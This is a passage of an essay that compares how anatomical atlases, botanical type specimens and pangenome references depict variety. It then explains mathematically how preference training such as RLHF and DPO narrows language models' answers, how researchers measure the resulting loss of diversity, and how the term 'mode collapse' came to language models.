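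A Dr. Ames complained that X-rays had "many tricks." R. Harvey Reed warned in 1898 that an operator could exaggerate a deformity, carelessly or deliberately, by how he fastened the plate and made the exposure. A New York doctor wanted witnesses to swear in court to the exact position of the patient and the equipment. The American Surgical Association unanimously advised its members to use their medical knowledge and learn to read the pictures themselves.

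The surgeons had an interest in doubting X-rays, because doubt protected them from lawsuits, but they were right about the geometry. Their remedies also show how little the machine had settled, since courts would still depend on sworn testimony about the position of the tube and on a surgeon's judgment to explain the shadow.

### Normal bones that look diseased

Rudolf Grashey had to teach doctors to read X-ray images. His German atlas of typical X-ray pictures of normal people went through six printings between 1905 and 1939. He avoided retouching, and where an uneven coating on a negative forced him to add a contour by hand, he said so. He also explained that some parts of the body leave no trace on the plate, that some marks on the plate match nothing an anatomist can find by dissection, and that outlines appear and vanish as the tube moves or the limb turns. One had to X-ray a skeleton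 with metal tags on its parts to learn how flattening three dimensions into two distorts bones.

A doctor can learn to allow for all of these effects. But Grashey printed only real individuals, which created a harder problem. Suppose an atlas shows one healthy ankle, and a doctor X-rays a patient's sore ankle and sees a small piece of bone behind the joint that isn't in the atlas. It could be a chip from a fracture or an extra bone that some healthy people have. The doctor can't tell from the atlas picture, however faithful it is, because it doesn't show how much healthy ankles vary. A picture of an ideal ankle would be no better, since every real ankle differs from it somehow.

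Grashey's answer was to collect pictures of the most striking rare deviations that were still normal and give them a "place of honor" in the X-ray laboratory. They would mark the boundary of the normal. Doctors kept mistaking unusual bones for diseased ones, and those who knew the pictures would be less likely to do so. He called the pictures *Steckbriefe*, or wanted posters, and set aside a series of them in the atlas.

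Daston and Galison see this as a break with all earlier atlas makers. Goethe, Albinus and Hunter disagreed about which picture could represent a class, but all believed that a single picture could. Grashey thought a picture established only that one particular arrangement of bones was normal, so he needed many pictures, and no number of them would cover every case.

This moved part of the judgment to the reader. Grashey had already decided that each bone on his posters was normal, and readers had to trust that decision. But when a patient's bones matched none of the pictures, readers had to judge for themselves.

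Pictures of extremes also don't show how often each one occurs, which a doctor needs to know. Suppose one in 100 patients with a sore ankle has a bone chip in a particular spot. If one in 20 healthy people has a harmless extra bone there, a shadow in that spot is five times as likely to be the extra bone as the chip. If only one in 10,000 has it, the chip is 100 times as likely as the extra bone.

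### Training the reader's eye

Physicists did the same with photographs from the cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible trails of droplets. Wolfgang Gentner, Heinz Maier-Leibnitz and Walther Bothe filled an atlas with several examples of each kind of event. In one photograph, an electron spirals through a magnetic field. They told the reader to notice the uneven spacing of the loops and a sudden change of curvature around the seventeenth loop, where the electron had given off a photon. Patrick Blackett wrote in his 1952 foreword to another atlas that such study is needed because only a person who can recognize every known type of event will spot an unknown one.

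Frederic and Erna Gibbs were even more open about relying on the reader. In 1941 they published an atlas of electroencephalography, the recording of the brain's electrical activity as wavering lines. They hoped to train readers to reach diagnoses "from subjective criteria", a phrase Christeller would surely have rejected. They wrote that measurements were useful and that readers should take them wherever possible, but that the most valuable instrument was a "seeing eye", which comes only from complete familiarity with the material.

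They compared this skill to telling members of two peoples apart at a glance, which they thought often worked better than any set of body measurements. But people feel sure of such guesses whether or not they are right, and they can't discover their mistakes just by looking. A reader of brain recordings is in a better position if they later learn what was wrong with the patient.

In their later book, Daston and Galison name this third ideal trained judgment. It is the ability to recognize kinds of things in images, which specialists learn from many examples shared within their community, often without being able to state a rule. Albinus relied on expert judgment too, but he exercised it before the plate went to the printer, and readers received only the result. The Gibbses printed the recordings and tried to teach the skill, so a reader who had learned it could disagree with them. The disadvantage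 is that the skill takes time to learn. A student can get a fair idea of a skeleton from ten minutes with Albinus's plates, but after ten minutes with the Gibbses' atlas most people would still see only wavy lines.

### The specimen that fixes a name

Daston (2004), in *Type Specimens and Scientific Memory*, finds similar changes in botany. In 1753 the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus published the names of about 6,000 plant species and varieties. He usually based his description of a species on several dried plants, other people's illustrations and sometimes living plants, for the same reason that Goethe worked from a series. He scolded a French botanist for listing 93 species of tulip where Linnaeus saw only one.

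By one estimate, the number of known plant species grew from about 10,000 in Linnaeus's time to about 60,000 by 1845. Botanists in different countries gave the same plants different names, and in one sample from the 1860s, 100 new genera had acquired 117 surplus names. Around 1900, American botanists, who worked far from the great European collections, pushed for a stricter rule that would tie each species name to one preserved plant, the holotype, which was often among the first found. Public collections now hold perhaps four million holotypes, and curators save even the fragments that fall off.

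According to Daston, naturalists at first chose a type specimen because it was a good example of its species, using the same experienced judgment as atlas makers. The new rule replaced that judgment with a procedure that European botanists disliked for being mechanical. It also produced what Daston considers a paradox, "an atypical type". She compares the holotype to an elected representative who doesn't resemble the voters. Botanists cope by comparing the holotype with the written description and other specimens, which takes a trained eye.

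The philosopher Joeri Witteveen replies that there is no paradox. In his view, Daston conflates showing what a species looks like with settling which species a name refers to.

Linnaeus ruled that when botanists split a genus, the old name should stay with the most typical part. But experts disagreed about what was typical. In the 1830s three ornithologists each picked a different genus as the type of the same bird family. New discoveries also kept changing what seemed typical. The entomologist John Westwood therefore proposed that a name should stay with whatever its original author had considered typical, even if no living expert agreed. Naturalists could then keep arguing about what was typical without changing the names.

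Suppose a botanist names a species after finding one stunted plant with white flowers. Later expeditions find thousands more plants of the species, nearly all tall with blue flowers. Botanists rewrite the description, but the name still belongs to whichever species includes the stunted plant, because the specimen that fixes a name doesn't have to be typical. If they later split the species in two, the name goes to the one that includes that plant.

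Daston considers and rejects the view that a holotype is only a sample to which a name is attached. If it were, she asks, why allow just one, when several would give a fuller picture of the species? Witteveen answers that a holotype serves to fix the name, not to depict the species. If there were two, they might turn out to belong to different species, and the name would then refer to both. Daston also holds that a description takes precedence when it clearly conflicts with the specimen, but Witteveen says this misreads the botanical code, which gives precedence to the specimen. The paleontologist Francis Bather had already recognized the risk of confusing species in 1893. He didn't object to composite portraits of species, made by Galton's method, but he warned that one could blend two species, so naturalists still needed single specimens to fix the names.

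Witteveen has the stronger case. Botanists wrote in their 1999 code that a type is "not necessarily the most typical or representative element" of its group, and they may describe the species from as many other plants as they like. Daston's account of how they work with specimens can still be accurate, but a rule about naming isn't a stage in the history of depiction. Naming and depicting are easy to confuse outside botany too, because people tend to remember the case that gave a thing its name. Alois Alzheimer first described the disease now named after him in a woman who was 51 when he met her, much younger than most people who have it.

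### How well the three-stage history holds up

If Witteveen is right, the problem extends beyond botany. Daston and Galison gave type specimens as their example when they claimed that historians could trace the same sequence, from truth to nature through mechanical objectivity to trained judgment, in scientific objects other than atlases.

Daston and Galison's book also describes a kind of objectivity held by philosophers and mathematicians who distrusted all images and accepted only abstract relations. Critics asked what this had in common with Christeller's photographs. Daston and Galison answered that every kind of objectivity counters some aspect of the self, though not always the same one. That answer is loose enough to cover almost any rule a scientist might adopt. The philosopher Thomas Sturm also asks why Daston and Galison study practices more than the arguments that persuaded scientists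 to change them. Witteveen would look for particular causes. For example, too many naturalists in too many places were naming things, which explains the holotype rule without any change in how scientists saw themselves. Daston and Galison think such explanations are too local to account for a pattern across many sciences.

The dates also don't form a neat sequence. Hunter printed portraits of individual bodies 153 years before Christeller's atlas, Sobotta was assembling mosaics in 1902, and today's field guides still show ideal birds. Daston and Galison call the order of the earlier kinds of picture a tendency, with several kinds in use at once. The order hardly matters to someone choosing how to depict a class, because the methods and reasons that the atlas makers described in their prefaces are still available.

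### From one genome to many

Geneticists have recently made a change much like Grashey's. For about two decades they compared nearly every human genome they studied with a single reference sequence of some three billion letters. The widely used version, GRCh38, is pieced together from the DNA of several people, so like Sobotta's mosaics it matches nobody. Many sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, and software places each fragment by matching it to the reference. If a patient has a stretch of DNA that the reference lacks, the fragments from that stretch match nothing or match the wrong place, and the geneticist may never detect it.

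A pangenome is a reference built from many people's genomes. It can be a graph in which shared DNA forms a single path that forks wherever people differ, so a fragment can match any branch. The Human Pangenome Reference Consortium's *Release Timeline* dates the first draft to May 2023. It contained the genomes of 47 people, or 94 copies, because everyone inherits one copy from each parent. *A draft human pangenome reference* (2023) reports that these included 119 million letters of variable DNA and 1,115 gene duplications that were not in GRCh38. Most of the added letters came from structural variants, which are large insertions, deletions and rearrangements. With the draft instead of GRCh38, analyses of short fragments made 34% fewer errors in finding small variants and detected 104% more structural variants per copy.

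The consortium's *HPRC Data Release 2* (May 2025) followed with genomes from 232 people. *HPRC2* (Lucas, Hebbar and colleagues, July 2026) describes a pangenome with "near-complete coverage of common genetic variation". This claim is limited to common variation. The table below gives the chance that a random sample from one population would miss a variant.

| People sampled | Genome copies | Misses a variant found on 1 copy in 100 | Misses a variant found on 1 copy in 1,000 |
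|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 47 | 94 | 39% | 91% |
| 232 | 464 | 0.9% | 63% |
| 350 | 700 | 0.1% | 50% |

The last row shows the planned size of the third release, which the consortium scheduled for summer 2026. The American Society of Human Genetics included a workshop on that release's data and tools in the program for its October meeting (ASHG, 2026).

Including more people doesn't fill the gaps left by stretches of DNA that nobody can read. Separate work is closing those gaps. *Complex genetic variation in nearly complete human genomes* (2025) reports that new sequences from 65 people closed 92% of the gaps in earlier sequences.

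Atlas makers who show a range also have to decide what to include in it. *An Icelandic pangenome reference* draws on 361 Icelanders and the consortium's first 94 copies, and contains about twice as many small variants as the consortium's draft. But its makers kept the Icelanders' structural variants out of the graph, because every added variant makes the graph more complex and the Icelandic sequences were lower quality.

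The consortium took its first genomes from an existing collection of cell lines, choosing them to cover as much genetic and geographic variation as possible. *Population Sampling and Representation* acknowledges that this collection can't capture the full range of human diversity, and describes the recruitment of new participants through a hospital system in New York City. A variant that is common in an unsampled population can still be missing, however many people from other populations join. And because the consortium picked people for their differences, the share of its genomes with a given variant doesn't show how common the variant is in any population. Like Grashey's posters, the pangenome shows that a variant exists, but a doctor who wants to know how many people in a particular population have it needs a separate survey.

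## How preference training pushes answers toward the most common one

Preference training can give nearly all the probability to an answer that started with a small lead, even though no one involved wanted that. Presumably nobody at OpenAI chose California as the state GPT-4 should name, whereas atlas makers chose which skeleton or orchid to draw, and many defended the choice in a preface.

### From votes to a score

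Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion and a model could say coffee or tea. Engineers show both answers to raters, and 60 out of 100 choose coffee. To turn such votes into a score, engineers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a reward, r, and sets the chance that a rater picks coffee at

exp(r of coffee) / [exp(r of coffee) + exp(r of tea)]

where exp(x) means e raised to the power x. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A 60-40 vote implies a gap of 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. An 80-20 vote implies 1.39, and an even vote implies zero. Raters can't compare every possible pair of answers, so engineers train the scoring model, called the reward model, to predict their votes.

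The reward gap between two answers reflects how many raters prefer one to the other, rather than how strongly they prefer it. If every rater slightly preferred coffee to tea, the vote would be 100 to 0 and the implied gap would be infinite. If half loved coffee and hated tea, and the other half felt the reverse, the gap would be zero.

### From the score to the trained model

Next, engineers adjust the assistant so that its answers earn high rewards. If they did nothing else, the ideal result would be a model that always gives the top-scoring answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a 51-49 vote would then be enough to eliminate the losing answer. The model might also drift into odd text that happens to score well, since the reward model is only a rough predictor. Engineers therefore keep a frozen copy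 of the model from before this stage, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty when the new model moves away from it. The quantity they maximize is

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the trained model's distribution over answers and π₀ is the reference model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the trained model concentrates on answers that were rare under the reference model. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives its usual range as 0.01 to 0.1.

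This objective has an exact best solution, or optimum:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The new probability of an answer y is its old probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

The formula assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training continues until no further gain is possible. Real training usually stops sooner, and β isn't always fixed. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first researchers to use this method on language models set a target for the KL and had a controller adjust β to stay near it. The worked examples below use a fixed β, so they show the direction training pushes a model, but a real model may not move as far.

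Suppose three good answers have 25%, 15% and 10% of the reference model's probability, and poor answers have the other half. The good answers all earn the same reward, and the poor ones earn one point less. With β at 0.1, each poor answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the good ones. The good answers end up with 50%, 30% and 20%, in the same proportions as before because their rewards are equal. The only variety lost is the poor answers, which the engineers meant to remove. So if one good answer displaces the others, something other than equal rewards must be responsible.

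### Raters who like familiar text

Zhang and colleagues blame the raters' taste. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. If raters do the same when they compare answers, two equally correct answers will not earn equal rewards. Zhang and colleagues express this by splitting the reward into two parts (leaving out a noise term):

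r(y) = true quality of y + α × ln π₀(y)

The second part increases with the probability that the reference model assigns to the text. This probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is, and the weight α sets how much typicality counts.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted weight was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of predictability and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, another base model (both ±0.07). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a weight of 0.57 means that raters will choose an answer about 64% of the time if its tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable as the other answer's.

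Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Among answers of equal quality, training thus raises each reference probability to the power γ. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, γ is 6.7, and shares of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. A mild taste for the familiar has nearly eliminated two answers that were just as good.

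This example is only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the likelihood per token, while the formula uses the likelihood of the whole answer. The two are the same for a one-token answer like "coffee". For a 200-token answer, if "per token" means the average, the same α would add only about 0.03 to the exponent instead of 5.7. The bias could still matter for long answers. Suppose one style of answer uses tokens that are on average 35% more probable than another style's. Its reward would be about 0.17 higher, and with β at 0.1, training would multiply the probability of each such answer, relative to one in the other style, by 5.5.

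Some of the measured weight could reflect the raters' reasonable preference for clarity. The pairs matched on correctness, but a clear, well-organized answer may be both more predictable and more helpful than an equally correct but muddled one. Training would still concentrate on the predictable answers and reduce variety, but that loss would be easier to defend.

Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in human ratings and used a formula to derive the resulting collapse toward the most common answer. Their remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt but not the training, as when they asked for several states with probabilities.

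### Small majorities become nearly unanimous

Even without a taste for the familiar, raters rarely split exactly evenly. Slocum and colleagues work out what happens to an uneven vote. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, then at the optimum

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × p^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, training raises the raters' shares to the tenth power. The table shows the trained model's probability for the more popular of two answers that were equally likely under the reference model.

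| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51-49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55-45 | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60-40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80-20 | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A 60-40 vote leads to 98% because the penalty is too small to stop the model at the raters' own proportions. Moving from an even split to 60-40 would raise the average reward by 0.041 and add a penalty of 0.002. Moving from an even split to 98-2 raises the average reward by 0.196 and adds a penalty of 0.061.

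The typicality example works the same way. When one answer has 50% of the reference probability and another has 30%, a weight of 0.57 implies that raters will prefer the first by about 57 to 43. Training raises that ratio to the tenth power and multiplies it by the original 50-to-30 ratio, which gives the 97-to-3 ratio. The raters' bias and the weak penalty together produce this shift, and either alone would produce a smaller one.

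Amplifying a majority is sometimes right. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If each rater spots the correct dose of a medicine 60% of the time, an assistant should give the majority's answer every time, not 60% of the time. But when raters choose between coffee and tea, or pick the best way to reduce income inequality, the minority hasn't made a mistake. The comparisons record only which answer each rater picked, so the formula applies the same power whether raters disagree because of errors or because of different preferences.

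Xiao and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call preference collapse, but this one comes from the reference model. Suppose β is 1, raters prefer coffee 60-40, and the reference model says coffee only 10% of the time. The trained model will say coffee 14% of the time, so most users will get the answer that most raters liked less. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise coffee to 87%, but a low β also turns small majorities into near-unanimity. With this kind of penalty, no single value of β reliably matches what the raters wanted.

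Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by generating pairs of answers with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and comparing the probabilities within each pair. One answer often had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible. Adding 20 tokens to an answer, each with a probability of 50%, makes it about a million times less likely. The result is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with the coin tosses, the probability of one exact string is a poor guide to how often a model gives that kind of answer.

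### Penalties that leave room for minorities

Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. They proved that, apart from terms that make no difference, this is the only such adjustment whose optimum matches the reward model's preferences exactly. In practice, it made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, because most possible strings of tokens are nonsense and the bonus rewards giving probability to them too. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training.

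They then limited the bonus to answers that the reference model finds reasonably likely, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This version cut the divergence between the trained models and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But with the settings that gave the 29% improvement, Llama-2-7B's average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Entropy was lower than with standard training in all nine settings they tried with that model. Evidently, a model can match raters' preferences between two given answers more closely without producing more varied answers.

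Slocum and colleagues kept more of the original penalty. They pointed out that KL consists of two terms. One is the entropy of the trained model, and the other, called cross-entropy, is high when the model gives answers that the reference model found improbable. Subtracting β × KL rewards the first and penalizes the second, with the same weight on each. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two separate weights. If w is the weight on entropy, the optimum becomes

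π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/w) × p^(1/w)

Setting w equal to β gives standard training. If the reference shares are equal and β is 0.1, standard training turns a 60-40 vote into 98-2. Raising w to 0.2 gives 88-12 instead, and raising it to 1 preserves the 60-40 split.

Raising w is like raising the temperature, except that it flattens the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. The most probable answer stays the most probable, and answers that contain nonsense stay improbable. Slocum and colleagues illustrate this with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. A version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO often named the doctor Amelia. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied, but also produced non-words such as "felded" and fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning with w at twice β varied the doctors and relatives with far fewer such errors.

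Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of three variety measures and three quality measures. On six of the nine, it also beat every tested method of cutting off unlikely tokens. On hard school mathematics problems, it beat standard DPO by 10% with 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84.

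Standard DPO outperformed the method on easy and medium problems, because a model gains more there from repeating its best approach than from trying another. Quality also fell at high values of w. Slocum and colleagues got their best results between standard training and full proportional representation, so they do not recommend the setting that would reproduce the raters' split exactly.

These experiments show that changing the weight on entropy changes how varied a 7-billion-parameter model's answers are, as the theory predicts. The shift from raters' votes of 60-40 to answers of 98-2 is derived from the theory and was not shown in these experiments. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier survey research in which language models often gave over 99% of their probability to the dominant opinion. That result fits the derivation but could have other causes.

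### When the best possible model is still narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that better training, with more data and computing power, often wouldn't bring the variety back, because the optimum itself is narrow. They find two common situations in which not every high-reward answer has a high probability at the optimum.

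A weak KL penalty can turn a small difference in reward into a very large difference in probability. If two answers are equally likely in the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with a penalty weight β of 0.001, training makes the one with the higher reward more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The same calculation shows how training amplifies majority preferences, but it applies to any score, including one that a program computes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. But that probability can be as low as one in 10⁴³, which is too small for the answer ever to appear in practice.

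In the other situation, rewards are equal but the reference model favors some correct answers over others. If one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another before training, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they compare the trained model with one that gives every correct answer a good chance. The earlier result that equal rewards cause no collapse rests on the same mathematics, but it compares the trained model with the reference model, which has the same variety among correct answers. The paper's title therefore fits unequal rewards better than equal ones, where training only preserves an existing imbalance.

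When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely at the optimum. In one of their examples, the familiar answer has a lower reward than the better one (0.75 instead of 1) but starts out about 6.7 times as likely. The two end up equally likely only if β is about 0.13. At 0.15 the familiar answer is more likely, at 0.10 the better one is, and at 0.01 the better one is about 10 billion times as likely. An engineer could in theory tune β to balance these two answers, but a different pair would need a different value.

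GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards. Their method sets a threshold for good answers and uses the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model as an anchor. Every other good answer then gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus of β × ln(anchor's reference probability / its own). For answers with reference probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and β at 0.1, the bonuses are 0, 0.05 and 0.09. These small bonuses give each answer a third of the probability at the optimum. Because the method replaces every good answer's original reward, it should also cancel a preference for familiar answers, unless that preference has already pushed an unusual answer below the threshold.

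The researchers tested it on a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B. The better of two versions produced 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for two standard methods and 4.0 for the model before training. It also scored higher with a reward model that hadn't been used in training. But when the researchers measured variety in meaning using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's content, its answers were no more varied than those of the standard methods, and all the trained models were less varied than the original.

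The rescaled optimum also makes every answer above the threshold equally likely, whether it is excellent or barely acceptable. Each string of text, rather than each idea, gets equal probability, so an idea that can be phrased in a thousand ways would be a thousand times as likely as an idea that can be phrased in only one.

Others have tried to change the penalty. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, start from the common finding that training on problems with checkable answers makes models better at solving a problem in one attempt but often worse at solving it in many. They replaced KL with other measures of distance that keep referring back to the original model's answers, which improved performance for both one attempt and many on mathematics and database queries. GX-Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the direction of the KL matters less than its weight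 and the sizes of the rewards. Both findings can hold, because drawing on the original model's answers can stop a model from losing solutions it used to find without making rare solutions as likely as common ones.

### Training can go further than its own target

GX-Chen and colleagues ran another experiment, whose results their formula doesn't explain. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both equally. At the optimum, the two numbers should have kept their original proportions. But in all except one of the runs with a standard KL penalty, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers. Usually it was 1, which the original model had favored, but in some runs it was 2. With the rescaled rewards, many runs kept a nearly even mix.

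So the training process can remove variety that its own target would keep. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. A model in training learns from answers that it generates itself, so it gets more practice at the answers it already gives often. In an idealized version without a penalty, they show that the logarithm of the ratio between answers i and j changes at the rate

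p(i) × a(i) − p(j) × a(j)

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. If two good answers have the same advantage, the more common one grows faster.

Suppose two equally good answers have 30% and 20% of the probability, and a wrong answer has the other 50%. Under this equation, the split between the good answers goes from 60-40 to roughly 83-17 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%.

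Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they call collapse inevitable. If every remaining answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the equation predicts no change. The most common answer's lead grows only while the model still gives lower-reward answers, and it grows more slowly as those become rarer. Sinha and colleagues also say that the equation holds with a KL penalty, but even a weak penalty pulls answers back toward their proportions in the reference model.

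Their experiments do show the effect. In a small grid world, a program could reach one goal by 35 paths and another by 7, and both goals gave the same reward. The program was trained with GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts. It found both goals early on but ended up going to the one with 35 paths nearly every time. An answer that can be worded in many ways may have a similar advantage in a language model.

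One fix divides the reward for each answer by how often that answer appears in the group of attempts. If 12 of 16 attempts give one answer and 4 give another, and both are right, each attempt at the rarer answer receives three times the reward, so the two answers get equal total reward. The test on language models used HypoSpace, a set of problems that each have a known list of valid answers. The share of valid answers that the model found rose from 16% to 44% on problems about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% on logical rules.

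To use this method, engineers have to be able to tell when two attempts give the same answer, which is easy for a number and hard for a story. The groups also have to be big enough to show which answers are rare. With groups of 4, the model found 18% of the valid answers on the cause-and-effect problems, compared with 44% for the best setting with groups of 16. At the new optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to its reward, so an answer with half the top reward will appear half as often as the best one. This works less well when mediocre answers get partial credit than when wrong answers get zero.

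Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies the same problem for answers graded only as right or wrong. A model that always gives the same right answer and a model that gives a hundred different right answers both earn a perfect score, so only the KL penalty favors keeping the variety. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its right ones in their old proportions. But a model may be unable to represent that distribution, and memorizing one right answer is much easier than spreading probability correctly over many.

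Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is right if the first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model picks each symbol based only on the previous one, so its choice of the last symbol can't depend directly on the first. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could get right by repeating the same symbol. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. This model had to lose accuracy to gain variety. At the setting that came as close as possible to covering all nine right sequences, only about 39% of its output was right.

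A larger toy model that could represent the ideal distribution also collapsed when β was small. It collapsed much less when Dymetman first trained it with a stronger penalty and then weakened the penalty. The smaller model's collapse suggests that a model's limits can be a cause, and the larger model's results suggest that the route taken in training can be one too. Dymetman says it is a prediction that either cause matters much in a large language model, and a 27-sequence example can't establish it.

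Two proposals from September 2026 build variety into training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes training a single model under numbered roles, with instructions as bare as "You are role 3", and rewarding it when answers from different roles are both good and different. Software can then collect one answer from each role. Without a role in the prompt, the model behaves in its standard way, so a user who just asks a question gets no benefit.

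*MaD-RL* (2026), from Meta, confirms that GRPO concentrates a model's answers on a single mode. It reports that higher temperatures and entropy bonuses help only somewhat, partly because they can only push tokens toward equal probabilities. Its method trains a model until some feature of its answers, such as which US state it names, follows a distribution that engineers specified in advance. For states, they would have to choose between equal shares, shares by population, and the frequencies found in ordinary writing, just as atlas makers had to decide what to depict before commissioning a drawing.

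## Where variety is lost in training and how the loss is measured

Preference training can turn a small majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers, but it comes after another stage, fine-tuning on examples. To learn which stage removes the most variety, researchers take a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from each stage. They have each checkpoint answer the same prompts many times and compare the answers. The result depends a good deal on what they count as a difference between two answers.

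### Four ways to count differences

Three answers to a question about a drug might be "The treatment is safe", "The treatment is unsafe" and "Patients face little danger". The first two differ by one word but contradict each other, while the first and third share no words but mean roughly the same thing.

The simplest measure counts distinct word sequences. Together, the safe and unsafe answers contain eight words, five of them distinct, and six two-word sequences, four of them distinct. In the safe and little-danger answers, all eight words and all six sequences are distinct, so this pair counts as more varied even though the two answers agree. Longer texts repeat more words by chance, so a common version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides the number of distinct sequences by the number expected from random draws from the vocabulary. Repetition within a single answer also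 lowers the score, so a story that repeats itself reduces measured variety even if no other story resembles it.

Researchers use sentence embeddings to compare meanings. A program converts each answer into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated, and the distance is 1 minus the similarity. If two of three answers are identical and the third has a similarity of 0.4 to each, the three distances are 0, 0.6 and 0.6, and their average is 0.4. Embeddings would probably, and correctly, place "safe" and "little danger" close together, but they might well do the same with "safe" and "unsafe", because those two sentences share a topic and nearly all their words.

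The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. Researchers put the similarities in a square table with a row and a column for each answer, divide every entry by the number of answers, and compute the table's eigenvalues, λ, which add to 1. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). Four identical answers score 1, and four unrelated ones score 4. Two pairs of identical answers, with each pair unrelated to the other, give eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 and score 2. Three copies of one answer plus one unrelated answer give 0.75 and 0.25 and score 1.75.

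Detecting contradiction requires a different tool, a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The score for a pair of answers starts at 1, subtracts the probability of implication and adds the probability of contradiction, and is averaged over both directions. It is near 0 for two answers that imply each other, 1 for unrelated answers and near 2 for contradictory ones. "Safe" and "unsafe" should score near 2, while "safe" and "little danger" should score near 0 if the classifier recognizes the paraphrase.

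### How "mode collapse" came to language models

Researchers working on image generators already used "mode collapse" for a program that had come to produce only a few kinds of picture. The pseudonymous researcher Janus popularized the term for language models in Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which also appeared on the forum LessWrong. Janus asked two OpenAI models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002, which had been tuned to follow instructions, strongly favored 97. It also kept answering the question "Are bugs real?" by saying that there was no one answer. When Janus rewrote the reply partway through and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same closing thought, that each person must decide.

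In the post's original title, Janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference training that uses a reward model. Janus then published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, because OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 that way. A commenter passed on OpenAI's explanation that it had fine-tuned the model on answers written by people and on model outputs that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7. According to another comment, those outputs came from a mix of earlier models. Some of these might have been RLHF models whose habits text-davinci-002 could have copied, but outsiders couldn't check.

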